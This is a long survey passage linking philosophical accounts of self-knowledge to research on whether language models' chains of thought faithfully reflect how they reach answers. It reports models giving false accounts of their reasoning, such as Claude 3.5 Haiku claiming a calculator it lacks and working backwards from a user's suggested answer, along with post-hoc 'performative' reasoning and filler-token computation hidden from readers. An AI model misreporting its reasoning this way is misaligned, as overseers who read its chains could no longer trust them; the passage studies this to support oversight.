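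Some beliefs are harder to find with this method because they do not respond to deliberation. Gertler imagines Nick, who grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck. As an adult he knows that this is a superstition and that people often spill salt without any misfortune. But when he spills some, he feels a sense of doom and has to throw a pinch over his shoulder. If someone asks whether he believes spilling salt brings bad luck, he considers the evidence and firmly says no. Gertler thinks he still believes it, because the belief explains how he acts and feels. He could discover it by imagining salt falling to the floor and noticing his dread, but that would mean looking inward.

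Defenders of transparency could deny that Nick's attitude is a belief, since it persists despite the evidence. Gertler answers that people often keep beliefs after losing their grounds for them, which psychologists call belief perseverance. Another reply, which she credits to Byrne, is that Nick also believes that salt is harmless, and the method correctly identifies this belief. She agrees, but points out that the method still misses the belief that makes him reach for the salt. In Moran's terms, Nick can attribute the superstition to himself but cannot avow it. That describes Nick well, but defenders who accept it concede that people learn what they endorse by considering the world, and what they endorse does not always guide their behaviour.

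The method is also less reliable for judging one's own confidence. Considering whether it is raining in New Delhi may leave someone with no opinion, or with a weak suspicion. Byrne adds rules for these cases. Under one of them, people conclude that they have no belief about p if they are badly placed to know about it. Conlan and colleagues point out that these rules, unlike the original, do not guarantee a true conclusion.

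### Whether the method is still inference

Other philosophers think that people learn their beliefs and desires by interpreting themselves. Krista Lawlor gives the example of Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". She cannot tell from the words alone whether she wants another child or is only daydreaming. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that it makes her happy, and infers that she wants another child. Peter Carruthers proposes that people interpret themselves and others with a single "mindreading" system, which works from sensory information and knowledge of the situation. He hypothesizes that it evolved for understanding other people and that humans later came to use it on themselves.

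Quassim Cassam also defends a self-interpretation account, and doubts that real people are rational enough for theories that derive self-knowledge from rationality. According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Cassam's book, if someone can infer "I believe p" from "I ought rationally to believe p", they can also infer "you believe p" from "you ought rationally to believe p". The inference would then not be a specially first-personal way of knowing.

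Byrne accepts that his method is inference. It differs from Katherine's because it starts from a fact about the world rather than from evidence about the person. Moran, by contrast, holds that someone who has to interpret themselves to learn what they think is alienated from their own attitudes. He sees the link between reasons and belief as a commitment people take on when they deliberate, not a premise about their psychology.

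Conlan and colleagues consider whether Byrne should drop inference and treat the rule as a pattern that people's thoughts simply follow. But something would have to explain the pattern, and the obvious candidate is a dedicated mechanism for detecting beliefs, which Byrne wanted to avoid. They also argue that nobody really follows the rule as he states it. The star Proxima Centauri either has more than two planets or it doesn't, so the rule requires everyone to believe either that they believe it does or that they believe it doesn't. A more sensible rule would apply only when a person's inquiry has led them to p. But to follow it, the person would have to know where their inquiry had led, which is already self-knowledge.

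These objections mostly concern whether the method gives people *knowledge*, and whether it explains self-knowledge without assuming it. They weaken much less the claim that someone who sincerely concludes p, and adds "I believe that p", is right about what they think at that moment. Conlan and colleagues call this claim plausible, though they add that a momentary judgement does not always produce a lasting belief.

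### From what one believes to why one believes it

People also look outward when someone asks *why* they believe something. Someone who expects a war might cite an arms race or a broken treaty rather than a fact about themselves. If Moran is right that people are entitled to assume their beliefs follow their reasons, it seems they could also explain a belief by giving the reasons for thinking it true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Keeling argues that even false explanations support this picture. She argues that people make up reasons for their attitudes because, as rational agents, they think they are obliged to know the rational basis of those attitudes.

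But "Why do you believe that?" can mean "What supports the belief?" or "What led you to hold it?" Considering the world can answer the first question, but it answers the second only if the considerations the person finds are the ones that actually led them to the belief.

Byrne's guarantee does not extend this far. He offers no rule for reasons, but an obvious candidate would be:

If q, and q supports p, believe that you believe p because of q.

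Anyone who uses this rule believes q and thinks it supports p, but that doesn't show that they believe p because of q. They may have believed p for years on other grounds and only just thought of q. Like "p, therefore I know that p", the rule gives a true conclusion only if a further condition holds, and the person can't check that condition by considering q and p more carefully.

A similar gap appears in Byrne's own account of intention. He suggests that people learn what they intend from what they are going to do, as in "I will go to the dinner party, so I intend to go." This would give the wrong result for a runner who knows that a marathon will wear down her sneakers but doesn't intend to wear them down. Byrne therefore says that people do not make the inference when they think their belief about what they will do rests on good evidence. He adds that finding out what evidence one has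 is more or less finding out what one believes, which his rule for belief already covers. But a person can have good evidence for a belief without basing the belief on it. Suppose a student has decided to fail an exam and also knows that she hasn't studied. She has good evidence that she will fail, but her belief that she will fail may rest on her decision instead, and she could not work out which from a list of her evidence.

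Psychological evidence suggests that the reasons people cite are often a poor guide to the causes. Gertler describes Lucy, who has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. Lucy happens to be worried about money when someone asks about their future. She thinks of Schroeder's poor prospects, caused by his obsession with playing the piano, and says she doubts they will ever marry. Her usual grounds for expecting to marry him don't come to mind because they are harder to put into words.

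Gertler bases Lucy loosely on 1993 research by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft on people's feelings about their partners, rather than their beliefs about the future. Wilson and Kraft observed that people explain their feelings with reasons that are plausible, accessible and easy to put into words. They wrote that such reasons "may not be a representative sample of the actual causes". Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave reasons of this kind when they praised the quality of identical stockings.

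Wilson and Kraft also noted that people who explain an attitude often change it to fit the reasons they have given. If Lucy's doubts about money last, she may come to believe that she won't marry Schroeder *because* of his prospects. Her explanation would then be true of her new belief, although it was not true of the old one.

When people explain a belief by considering the world, their answer is more trustworthy if they have only just formed the belief. If someone notices a broken treaty and concludes from it that war is likely, the treaty they cite is also what led them to that conclusion. Their explanation of a belief they already held is less trustworthy, because they may find good reasons for it that played no part in forming it. *Knowing our Reasons*, a thesis held at the University of Southampton, accordingly discusses how people know their "motivating reasons" separately from how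 they know their beliefs.

### Beliefs and reasons in language models

Singh and colleagues name Byrne's procedure as one way a system might know its own states indirectly, but they set it aside. The philosophers discussed here wrote about people, so what follows extends their arguments to models and does not report findings about any model.

Suppose someone asks a model whether it believes that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark. The model could consider whether Copenhagen *is* the capital, conclude that it is, and answer "Yes, I believe so." Its answer would depend on what it had stored about Denmark, so there would be computation-to-text dependence. But the model would not need a second-order representation, because it would never have to represent one of its own hidden states as a hidden state.

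Byrne's guarantee would hold only if the model used its answer about Copenhagen to answer the question about its belief. Training could instead have taught it a stock reply to any question containing "do you believe", such as a denial that it has beliefs. Its self-report would then not depend on its answer about Copenhagen. Whether models have beliefs at all is also disputed. If they don't, the method could show at most how the model would answer the question about the world.

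Even a correct report of this kind would not count as privileged access by Song and colleagues' definition, because an outsider could learn just as much, with about the same amount of computation, by asking the same model whether Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark.

In Jordi Fernández's variant of the transparency account, a person who sees snow falling can base two beliefs directly on what they see: that it is snowing, and that they believe it is snowing. The second belief is not based on the first. In a model, the prompt could similarly produce an answer and a matching self-report by two separate routes. The two would usually agree, but if researchers changed only the internal state behind the answer, the self-report would stay the same. Agreement between a report and an answer is therefore weak evidence that one depends on the other.

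A model could also have a counterpart to Nick's superstition. Suppose a model that recommends job applicants slightly favours men. If someone asks whether it thinks an applicant's sex matters, it considers the question and answers, with good arguments, that sex does not matter. The model might reach this conclusion whenever it reasons about the question explicitly, but the answer could still be a poor guide to how it ranks applicants.

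The difference between what supports an answer and what caused it also helps to explain why Haiku misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. The school method it described correctly shows why the sum is 95, but the researchers had asked how Haiku got 95, and the method is a false account of that. Schoolbook explanations of addition show why a sum is right, so a model that imitates them would tend to justify its answer even when asked how it reached it.

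A chain of thought is mostly about the problem. "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" is about numbers, not the model that writes it, just as a mathematician's written working is not a record of everything they thought. Even "I think the answer is 95" need not describe the model. If García Rodríguez's distinction applies here, the sentence may simply state a conclusion. Someone who judges the chain as a report of inner states is therefore treating it as something it usually isn't.

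A chain can thus fail as a report but still work as reasoning, like the list the Catalan program writes when it adds 10 to every number. A chain can also mislead without containing anything false. If a model's answer of 95 is fixed before it starts writing, its working may be correct arithmetic that plays no part in the answer. A reader who checks the arithmetic will find no mistake, but will be wrong if they conclude that the working produced the answer. That error matters a great deal to anyone who reads the chain to oversee the model.

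That reader needs the model to have based its answer on the written steps, as the person had just based the conclusion that war was likely on the broken treaty. The model doesn't need to have observed itself. One way to test whether the answer depended on the steps is to change them and see whether the answer changes.

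## When the answer depends on the written reasoning

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by changing the reasoning while keeping the question and the model the same. They run many trials because token sampling is partly random. The imagined adder passes this test because its answer changes from 95 to 85 when someone replaces "carry the 1" with "carry 0".

A language model's chain of thought is part of its input, so researchers can easily replace it with any other text and see what the model concludes. They can't do the same with a person, because they can't return someone to the moment before they concluded that war was likely and give them a different thought about a broken treaty.

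### How much of an effect passes through the text

A cue in a prompt, such as a remark about which answer is right, can change a model's answer either directly or by first changing the written reasoning. Causal mediation analysis, a method Judea Pearl set out in 2001, separates these two paths. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied it to chains of thought.

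Let x be the question alone and x_h the question with the cue. Let c be the text the model writes for x, and c_h the text it writes for x_h. Then p(x, c) is the probability that the model chooses the answer the cue suggests when it has question x and text c in front of it. Averaged over many questions, the effects are:

Total effect = p(x_h, c_h) − p(x, c)

Direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

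To measure the cue's direct effect, researchers add the cue but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the cue out but paste in the reasoning the model wrote with the cue present.

In an example with invented numbers, a model chooses option A 20% of the time. When the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is A, the model chooses A 70% of the time, so the total effect is 50 percentage points. Researchers then remove the opinion from the prompt but keep the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. The model now chooses A 60% of the time. The indirect effect, which passes through the written reasoning, is 60 − 20 = 40 points. The other 10 points appear only when the researchers put the opinion back.

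Measuring the direct effect requires one more measurement, with the professor's opinion in the prompt and the old text below it. If the model then chooses A 30% of the time, the direct effect is 10 points, and the two effects add up to the total of 50. If it instead chooses A 50% of the time, the direct effect is 30 points, and the two add up to 70, which is more than the total. This happens when the opinion and the text can each produce part of the same change alone. The share that "passes through the text" then depends on whether the opinion is already in the prompt when the new text is added. Adding the text raises the rate of choosing A from 20% to 60% without the opinion, but only from 50% to 70% with it.

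Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects in three small models on three sets of questions, using only chains that did not mention the cue. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for every model on every set. The direct effect was larger on two of the sets for Google's gemma-3-4b, while the indirect effect was larger on two for Meta's Llama-3-8B. Which effect was larger also depended on the cue. A cue that gave away the answer in the prompt's metadata acted mostly directly, while a subtler one, which marked the right options in a few worked examples with black squares, acted mostly through the text. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the text written under the metadata cue made the suggested answer less likely.

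An indirect effect doesn't show which part of the text produced it. If the pasted text ends with "so the answer is A", the model could copy the answer from that line and ignore everything above it. Researchers have to edit the reasoning steps to find out whether they affect the answer.

### Four tests from 2023

Lanham and colleagues did this in four ways. Their main model was an assistant with 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight test sets after writing chains of reasoning that averaged four sentences. The researchers designed each test to rule out one way a chain could be unfaithful, and did not treat any test as proof that a chain was faithful.

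The truncation test cuts the chain of reasoning off after each sentence and has the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences made no difference to that answer. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions.

Truncation removes the content of the later sentences, but it also gives the model fewer forward passes before it answers. Inserting a mistake changes the content without cutting the chain short. A second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the tested model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%,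 which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Ranked by how much the answers depended on the written reasoning, the test sets came out in nearly the same order as under truncation, with algebra highest and easy science lowest.

A chain's word choice or punctuation might also affect the answer, apart from the chain's meaning, by carrying a code that the model can use but people can't see. To check for this, Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the earlier parts of each chain without seeing the question. They didn't have it reword the last steps because the tested model almost always stated its answer there, and a reworded conclusion would still give the answer away. Accuracy hardly changed, so the chains' usefulness probably didn't come from their particular wording.

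In the last test, they replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, which gave the model as many extra passes as a chain would, but no content. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets and fell slightly on some. They concluded that extra passes alone did not lead this model to do helpful unstated reasoning.

The results also showed that answers can depend on a chain that barely improves accuracy or even lowers it. On a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing a chain raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on the chain more than they did for any other set except algebra. On a set about choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, chains lowered accuracy by almost five points, but the answers depended on them more than they did for the science sets.

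Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes by how often the answer with a chain differs from the answer without one. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. In sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, the chain also made less difference for larger models and easier sums. A model that can get the answer without a chain depends less on the one it writes. But the smallest models did not depend on their chains most, probably because they couldn't yet make much use of them.

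Lanham and colleagues describe this result as larger models producing less faithful reasoning. The measure supports a narrower claim, that larger models' answers depend less on the written reasoning. When adding two numbers, a large model might add the ones, carry, and add the tens in its hidden states, then write down exactly those steps. Its answer would stay the same however the text was edited, so the test would count a true account as unfaithful. They acknowledge that they had no separate way to find out how the model reasoned.

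These models are old, and newer ones write much longer chains, but much of that text also seems to make little difference. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, reported in Quanta Magazine, found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely reduced performance.

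### Erasing a step from the model

Editing a model's chain of thought doesn't change the model's knowledge. Suppose a model writes "armor is made of metal" and then answers that a suit of armor conducts electricity. If someone deletes that sentence, the model can still use the fact, so its answer will probably stay the same even if the fact was essential to it.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tried to remove the fact from the model instead. They split each chain into sentences and, one sentence at a time, adjusted the model's parameters until it became less likely to write that sentence. They changed only the parts of the network where earlier research had located stored facts. They targeted only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because otherwise the model tended to lose its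 ability to write out reasoning at all. Then they asked the altered model the original question again and had it answer without writing anything first. If erasing any one sentence changed the answer, they counted the chain as faithful.

The method works only if the erasure is precise. The altered models kept between 95% and nearly 100% of their original answers to other questions from the same set, and their scores on a general knowledge exam hardly changed.

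Tutek and colleagues compared their method, which erases a sentence, with inserting a mistake. They tested four small models on four sets of questions, and erasure changed the answer more often in most cases. For Llama-3-8B on difficult science questions, for example, erasure changed the answer for 40% of the chains, compared with 16% for an inserted mistake. But for Microsoft's Phi-3 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, erasure changed only 22% of the answers, while mistakes changed 50%.

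The model answered each of these questions the same way with and without a chain. Lanham and colleagues' simplest measure would therefore count every one of these chains as making no difference, even though erasing a chain's content often changed the answer.

However, the altered model writes no reasoning in the final step, so the experiment can't show that the text produced the answer. It shows that the model relied on information that the text also contains, which is evidence that the text matches the computation in some respect. Tutek and colleagues call what they measure "parametric" faithfulness, to distinguish it from the "contextual" faithfulness that text edits measure.

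An answer may stay the same after an erasure because the chain was unfaithful, because the erasure missed where the model stores the fact, or because the model had another way to reach the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as a minimum, provided that the changes come from the erasure and not from accidental damage.

They also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. The ratings barely correlated with how much erasing each step lowered the probability of that answer (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). The steps that seemed most important to a reader would often have had little effect on the model's answer.

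### Harder questions and greater reliance

Lanham and colleagues suspected that models rely on a chain of reasoning when they cannot solve the problem without one. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on a larger scale. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several written steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, point out and correct the error, or carry on as if the error weren't there. They call a chain "load-bearing" to the extent that the model follows the error.

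The experiments used grade-school mathematics problems, exam questions on a wide range of subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the share of corrupted chains that led to a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Exam questions | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
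| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed the error more often on the problem sets where their accuracy was lower. But Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operators in the mathematics problems and verbal claims in the other two sets, for example by ruling out the correct option, so the type of edit could also explain the difference. To check this, they tested Gemma with the edit types swapped. Verbal edits to the mathematics problems misled it only 6.5% of the time, so the low figure there was not due to the type of edit. Changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard misled it 64.5% of the time.

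Verbal edits to that same arithmetic task misled Gemma only 18.6% of the time, so the type of edit can matter a great deal in calculation tasks. But in Jia and Mu's statistical model of all the data, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for less than 1%. They consider a comparison within the exam questions their cleanest evidence, because the format and the edits were the same throughout. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in a subject called "global facts".

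The automatic labels probably exaggerated the difference. They came from a simple rule that counted an answer as a followed error if it marked the answer wrong, and on some BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where the answer is a word or an option letter, it marked right answers wrong. Two people labelled a random sample and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. They found 15% for the exam questions and zero for the mathematics, so the order stayed the same but the differences were smaller.

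The DeepSeek model, which learned to reason at length from a stronger model, only partly fits the pattern. It followed errors much less often than the other two on the exam questions and BIG-Bench Hard, although it usually failed the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Jia and Mu attribute the lower rate to the model's habit of checking its own work, and note that selecting longer chains excluded many easy exam questions. None of the three models has more than 9 billion parameters.

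Theory gives a reason to expect models to rely on written reasoning when a problem is hard. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) describes reasoning as a search in which the result of each step determines the next step and when to stop. If a problem needs more successive steps than one forward pass allows, the model has to use the text to reach the answer.

This fits the arithmetic well, but it doesn't explain "global facts", where there is little to work out. A model that doesn't know a fact may accept whatever the chain states, especially since one type of edit inserted a confidently worded wrong answer. Jia and Mu report that Llama showed some deference of this kind even on grade-school mathematics. So when a model follows an inserted error, this shows that the text can determine the answer, but not that the model was using the text to reason.

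### Dots in place of reasoning

An answer can also depend on the presence of text but not on its content. Lanham and colleagues tested for this with their rows of dots and did not find it, but later experiments did.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained very small models on a puzzle about lists of two-digit codes. The model has to say whether the list contains three codes whose first digits add up to a number ending in 0 and whose second digits do too. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 does, because the last three codes give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On longer lists, models that had to answer at once did badly, while models that first produced a row of dots got every puzzle right.

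Pfau and colleagues describe how dots could help. At each dot, one layer of the model can add a different pair of codes, and the next layer can search the list for a third code that cancels the pair. At the end, the model checks whether there was a match at any dot. The computation happens in the hidden states at the dots, so the visible tokens can all be the same.

This works because the pairs can all be added at the same time. Dots let a model compute more in parallel, but they don't let it build each step on the result of the last, as written steps do. A model with dots stays within a class of problems called TC⁰, which a fixed number of parallel stages can solve, while a model that writes enough real steps can go beyond it. The small models also learned to use the dots only when their training included written solutions that split the puzzle into independent parts. Ordinary step-by-step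 solutions were not enough. Pfau and colleagues thought that the large models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from dots.

Some large models now benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler between the question and the answer for two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Ascending numbers or the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help.

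The gains depend on the task and the model. When DeepSeek had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, filler raised its accuracy only from 21% to 24%. Qwen 3, another very large model, improved slightly on a spelling task and not at all on addition. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Ryan Greenblatt in which counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

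Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, not to reason in words and showed it some examples with filler. It wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46% when it counted to 25. In DeepSeek V3, replacing the hidden states stored at the dots with those from another question pushed the model's answer towards the other question's answer, so the states held something specific to each question.

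The model does worse if someone deletes the dots, so by the simplest version of the test, its answers depend on the text it has written. But a row of dots isn't a faithful account of how it solved the equations. Ordinary sentences could work the same way. Pfau and colleagues point out that a model could use a polite repetition of the user's question as filler. It could also use a plausible chain of reasoning as filler while ignoring its content.

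Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing what the chain says while keeping its length the same. Deleting or shortening the chain can't distinguish them, because it removes the words and the extra passes together. If writing "carry 0" makes the model answer 85, the model is using the content. But the content sometimes matters little. According to Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University found in 2025 that replacing a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant reasoning did not harm its performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares such text to the words people mumble to jog their memory, which can help even when they are wrong.

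### Edits that the model works around

An answer that stays the same after an edit is even harder to interpret. Suppose the imagined adder could also check its working. If someone changed "carry the 1" to "carry 0", it might detect that 6 + 9 is more than 9 and still answer 95. It would seem to have ignored the text, even though it takes its answer from the text on every ordinary run. The same could happen if it had a second way to get the sum, like Haiku's estimate of the total, and used it only when the written steps looked wrong.

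In the Brown University study *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found signs that this happens in a real model. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers. The model might work out 111 + 435 as 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They wrote 256 chains in this format and changed one number at a time. If they replaced 511 with 611 at the start of the second sum, a model that relied on the text should have continued with 641.

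On average, the model gave the result that followed from the edited text only 39% of the time. Even when it just had to repeat the total from the previous line, it repeated an altered total only about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

The researchers then let the model keep writing after the edit and labelled 60 of the results by hand. In 73% of them, the model noticed the error and corrected it openly. In 3%, it followed the error to a wrong total. In the rest, it reached the right total in less straightforward ways. In one case, they had changed the first part of 175 from 100 to 500, and the model wrote "252 + 500 - 325", which makes the error look like a deliberate detour. In another, its working came to 601, but it gave the correct total, 901.

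Kang and colleagues regard detours and sudden switches of this kind as justifications for an answer the model had already reached. They are more cautious about the open corrections. The model may really have checked the sum, or it may already have had the total and detected that the written steps were leading to a different one.

Both explanations concern what the model does after an edit. To test whether the edit itself had changed how the model worked, Kang and colleagues controlled its attention, which determines how much each position in the text draws on every other. They recorded attention patterns from unedited sums and forced the model to use them on edited ones. For the second sum in the chain, the model then gave the result that the edited text called for in 73% of cases, compared with 21% when its attention was not controlled. With patterns from other edited sums, the figure was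 15%, so forcing a pattern was not enough to produce the increase.

The model seems to rely less on a number that looks wrong and to get the result from somewhere else. Measuring the number's effect by editing it would give 21%, which might suggest that the model mostly ignores its own working. But the model may rely on the number much more on ordinary runs, where it is correct. Earlier research found that when researchers disable one component of a network, others sometimes take over its work, and changing a single digit seems to have had a similar effect here.

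When Kang and colleagues made the change inside the model instead of in the text, changing the middle layers usually produced the altered sum, while changing the early or late layers usually did not. They suggest that the model checks for inconsistencies in its early layers, so it does not detect a change made after them, and that it has already computed a result by the last layers.

Forcing attention patterns on a model is itself an intervention, so the 73% doesn't directly measure ordinary runs either. The effect was weaker in most other steps. Three-digit addition is also easy enough for the model to have a second way to reach the answer, which it may lack on a problem it can only solve in writing.

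## Comparing the text with activity inside the model

Editing a chain of thought tests whether the answer depends on the text, but not whether the text would have been different if the model's computation had been different. To test that, researchers have to read or change the model's hidden states and compare what happens there with what the model wrote.

### Probes, patches and attribution graphs

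A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read one fact from a model's hidden states. To build a simple one, they collect the states from many questions the model went on to answer "yes" and many it answered "no". They average each group and subtract:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The probe gives "yes" a higher probability when the direction of a new hidden state is closer to w. If the probe predicts the model's answers to questions that weren't used to build it, the hidden states contain information about the answer. But this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

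Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found this problem with carrying in addition. Probes could detect whether a column in a sum received a carry from the hidden states of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Dalton then shifted the hidden states along the probes' directions to try to add or remove a carry, but the answers did not change as they would have if the carry had been different.

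Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses a piece of information. Researchers run the model on two problems, copy hidden states from one run into the other, and see what changes. In 214 + 358, for example, a 1 carries into the tens column and the sum is 572. If a patch removed only that carry, the model should answer 562. Dalton patched 64 pairs of problems in which the swap should have changed exactly one digit, and never got the predicted answer. A related method, which learns what part of a state to swap, produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of pairs at best.

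A patch that changes the answer in exactly the predicted way is good evidence that the model uses what the researchers copied. A failed patch is harder to interpret, because the model may spread the carry over many places, Dalton may have patched the wrong ones, or the model may not use carries as people do.

Researchers using probes and patches need to know in advance what to look for, and an attribution graph can suggest it. To make such graphs, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for parts of Haiku, made of 30 million "features" that often respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or number. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced each other and the next token, then removed the weak links. The result is a rough outline of how the prompt led to that token. They held the model's attention fixed, so the graph doesn't show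 why the model drew on one part of the prompt and not another. They therefore regard a graph as a hypothesis, which they test by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

Their graphs usually show several routes. Haiku reached "Austin" partly through Texas, but features for Dallas also promoted "Austin" directly. Šekrst's imagined explanation, which goes through Texas, would therefore match one route and omit the other. Pan and colleagues describe research in which models skipped the middle step on some questions. When the researchers removed such shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three.

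### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three of Haiku's written calculations with what happened inside the model. In the first, the graph shows that Haiku found the square root of 0.64 by computing the square root of 64, which matches the step it wrote.

In the second case, Haiku needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it doesn't have, and gave a number. The graph contains no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without regard for the truth. They can't rule out a calculation that their method misses. For instance, Haiku might have favoured certain digits because cosines are most often close to 1 or −1.

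The third calculation used the same cosine, but the user added that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so a cosine of 0.8 would lead to 4. In the graph, the 0.8 that Haiku wrote traces back to features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5. Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer, but presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine.

The researchers checked this in the real model. When they suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, Haiku became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the answer that the user suggested, Haiku's written reasoning in the cosine problem consistently ended at the new number. In the square-root problem, Haiku still calculated 8 whatever the user suggested, despite some second-guessing.

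The 0.8 therefore depended on activity inside the model, since suppressing the division made Haiku less likely to write that number. But it didn't depend on the process the text describes, because Haiku never calculated a cosine. If researchers only tested whether the text changes when the hidden states change, the first and third calculations would both pass. They also need to check that the text describes the part of the computation it depends on.

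The three examples come from one model, and the researchers had a good idea of what they would find in each. They call the examples somewhat artificial and note that auditing a model without such expectations would be harder. They also couldn't explain why Haiku used the suggested answer, because their graphs treat attention as fixed.

### A match that only the researchers can see

Lindsey and colleagues knew that the square-root step was faithful because they could compare the text with the graph. Haiku didn't need that comparison to write the step; it computed a result and wrote it down. Similarly, when a pocket calculator displays 8, a technician could measure the voltages in its circuits and confirm that the display matches what the circuits computed, although no part of the calculator examines another part to report on it.

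An outside researcher can therefore establish that a text matches a computation even if nothing in the model reads the model's own states. Probes don't show introspective access either. When researchers use a probe to find an answer in the hidden states, they are reading those states themselves, and the model may be unable to. These methods can show that stated reasoning is faithful in the dependence sense, but not whether the model could also observe what it is doing. Testing that requires asking the model about its states, for example after injecting a concept into them.

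### Answers that researchers can read early

Probes can also show when a model settles on an answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the last token before the reasoning starts, using yes-or-no questions and five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.98 or higher for questions about anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped the models most.

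Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model was writing. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding equally large random directions did. The reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. Asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible, the altered model wrote that he was a basketball player and reached the wrong answer. In other cases the model wrote true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from changing the answer directly. In the one reasoning model they tested, adding the direction rarely changed the answer.

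In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the whole chain of reasoning in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. At each point in a chain, they predicted the model's final multiple-choice answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the hidden states, prompted the model to answer immediately, and had a second language model judge whether the text so far had reached an answer. They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding.

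The questions came from two sets. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains difficult graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the easier set, the probe and the forced answer were often right from the start of the reasoning, long before the reader could tell from the text. In 215 of 522 chains from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never dropped below that. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence was over 90% before the model had written anything, but the model wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times.

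On the harder questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader became more accurate over the course of a chain, with zero meaning that the rates were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For gpt-oss, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so its text still revealed its answer late on hard questions. How hard a question is also depends on the model. In the smallest DeepSeek model (1.5 billion parameters), the probe started near chance even on the easier set and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain.

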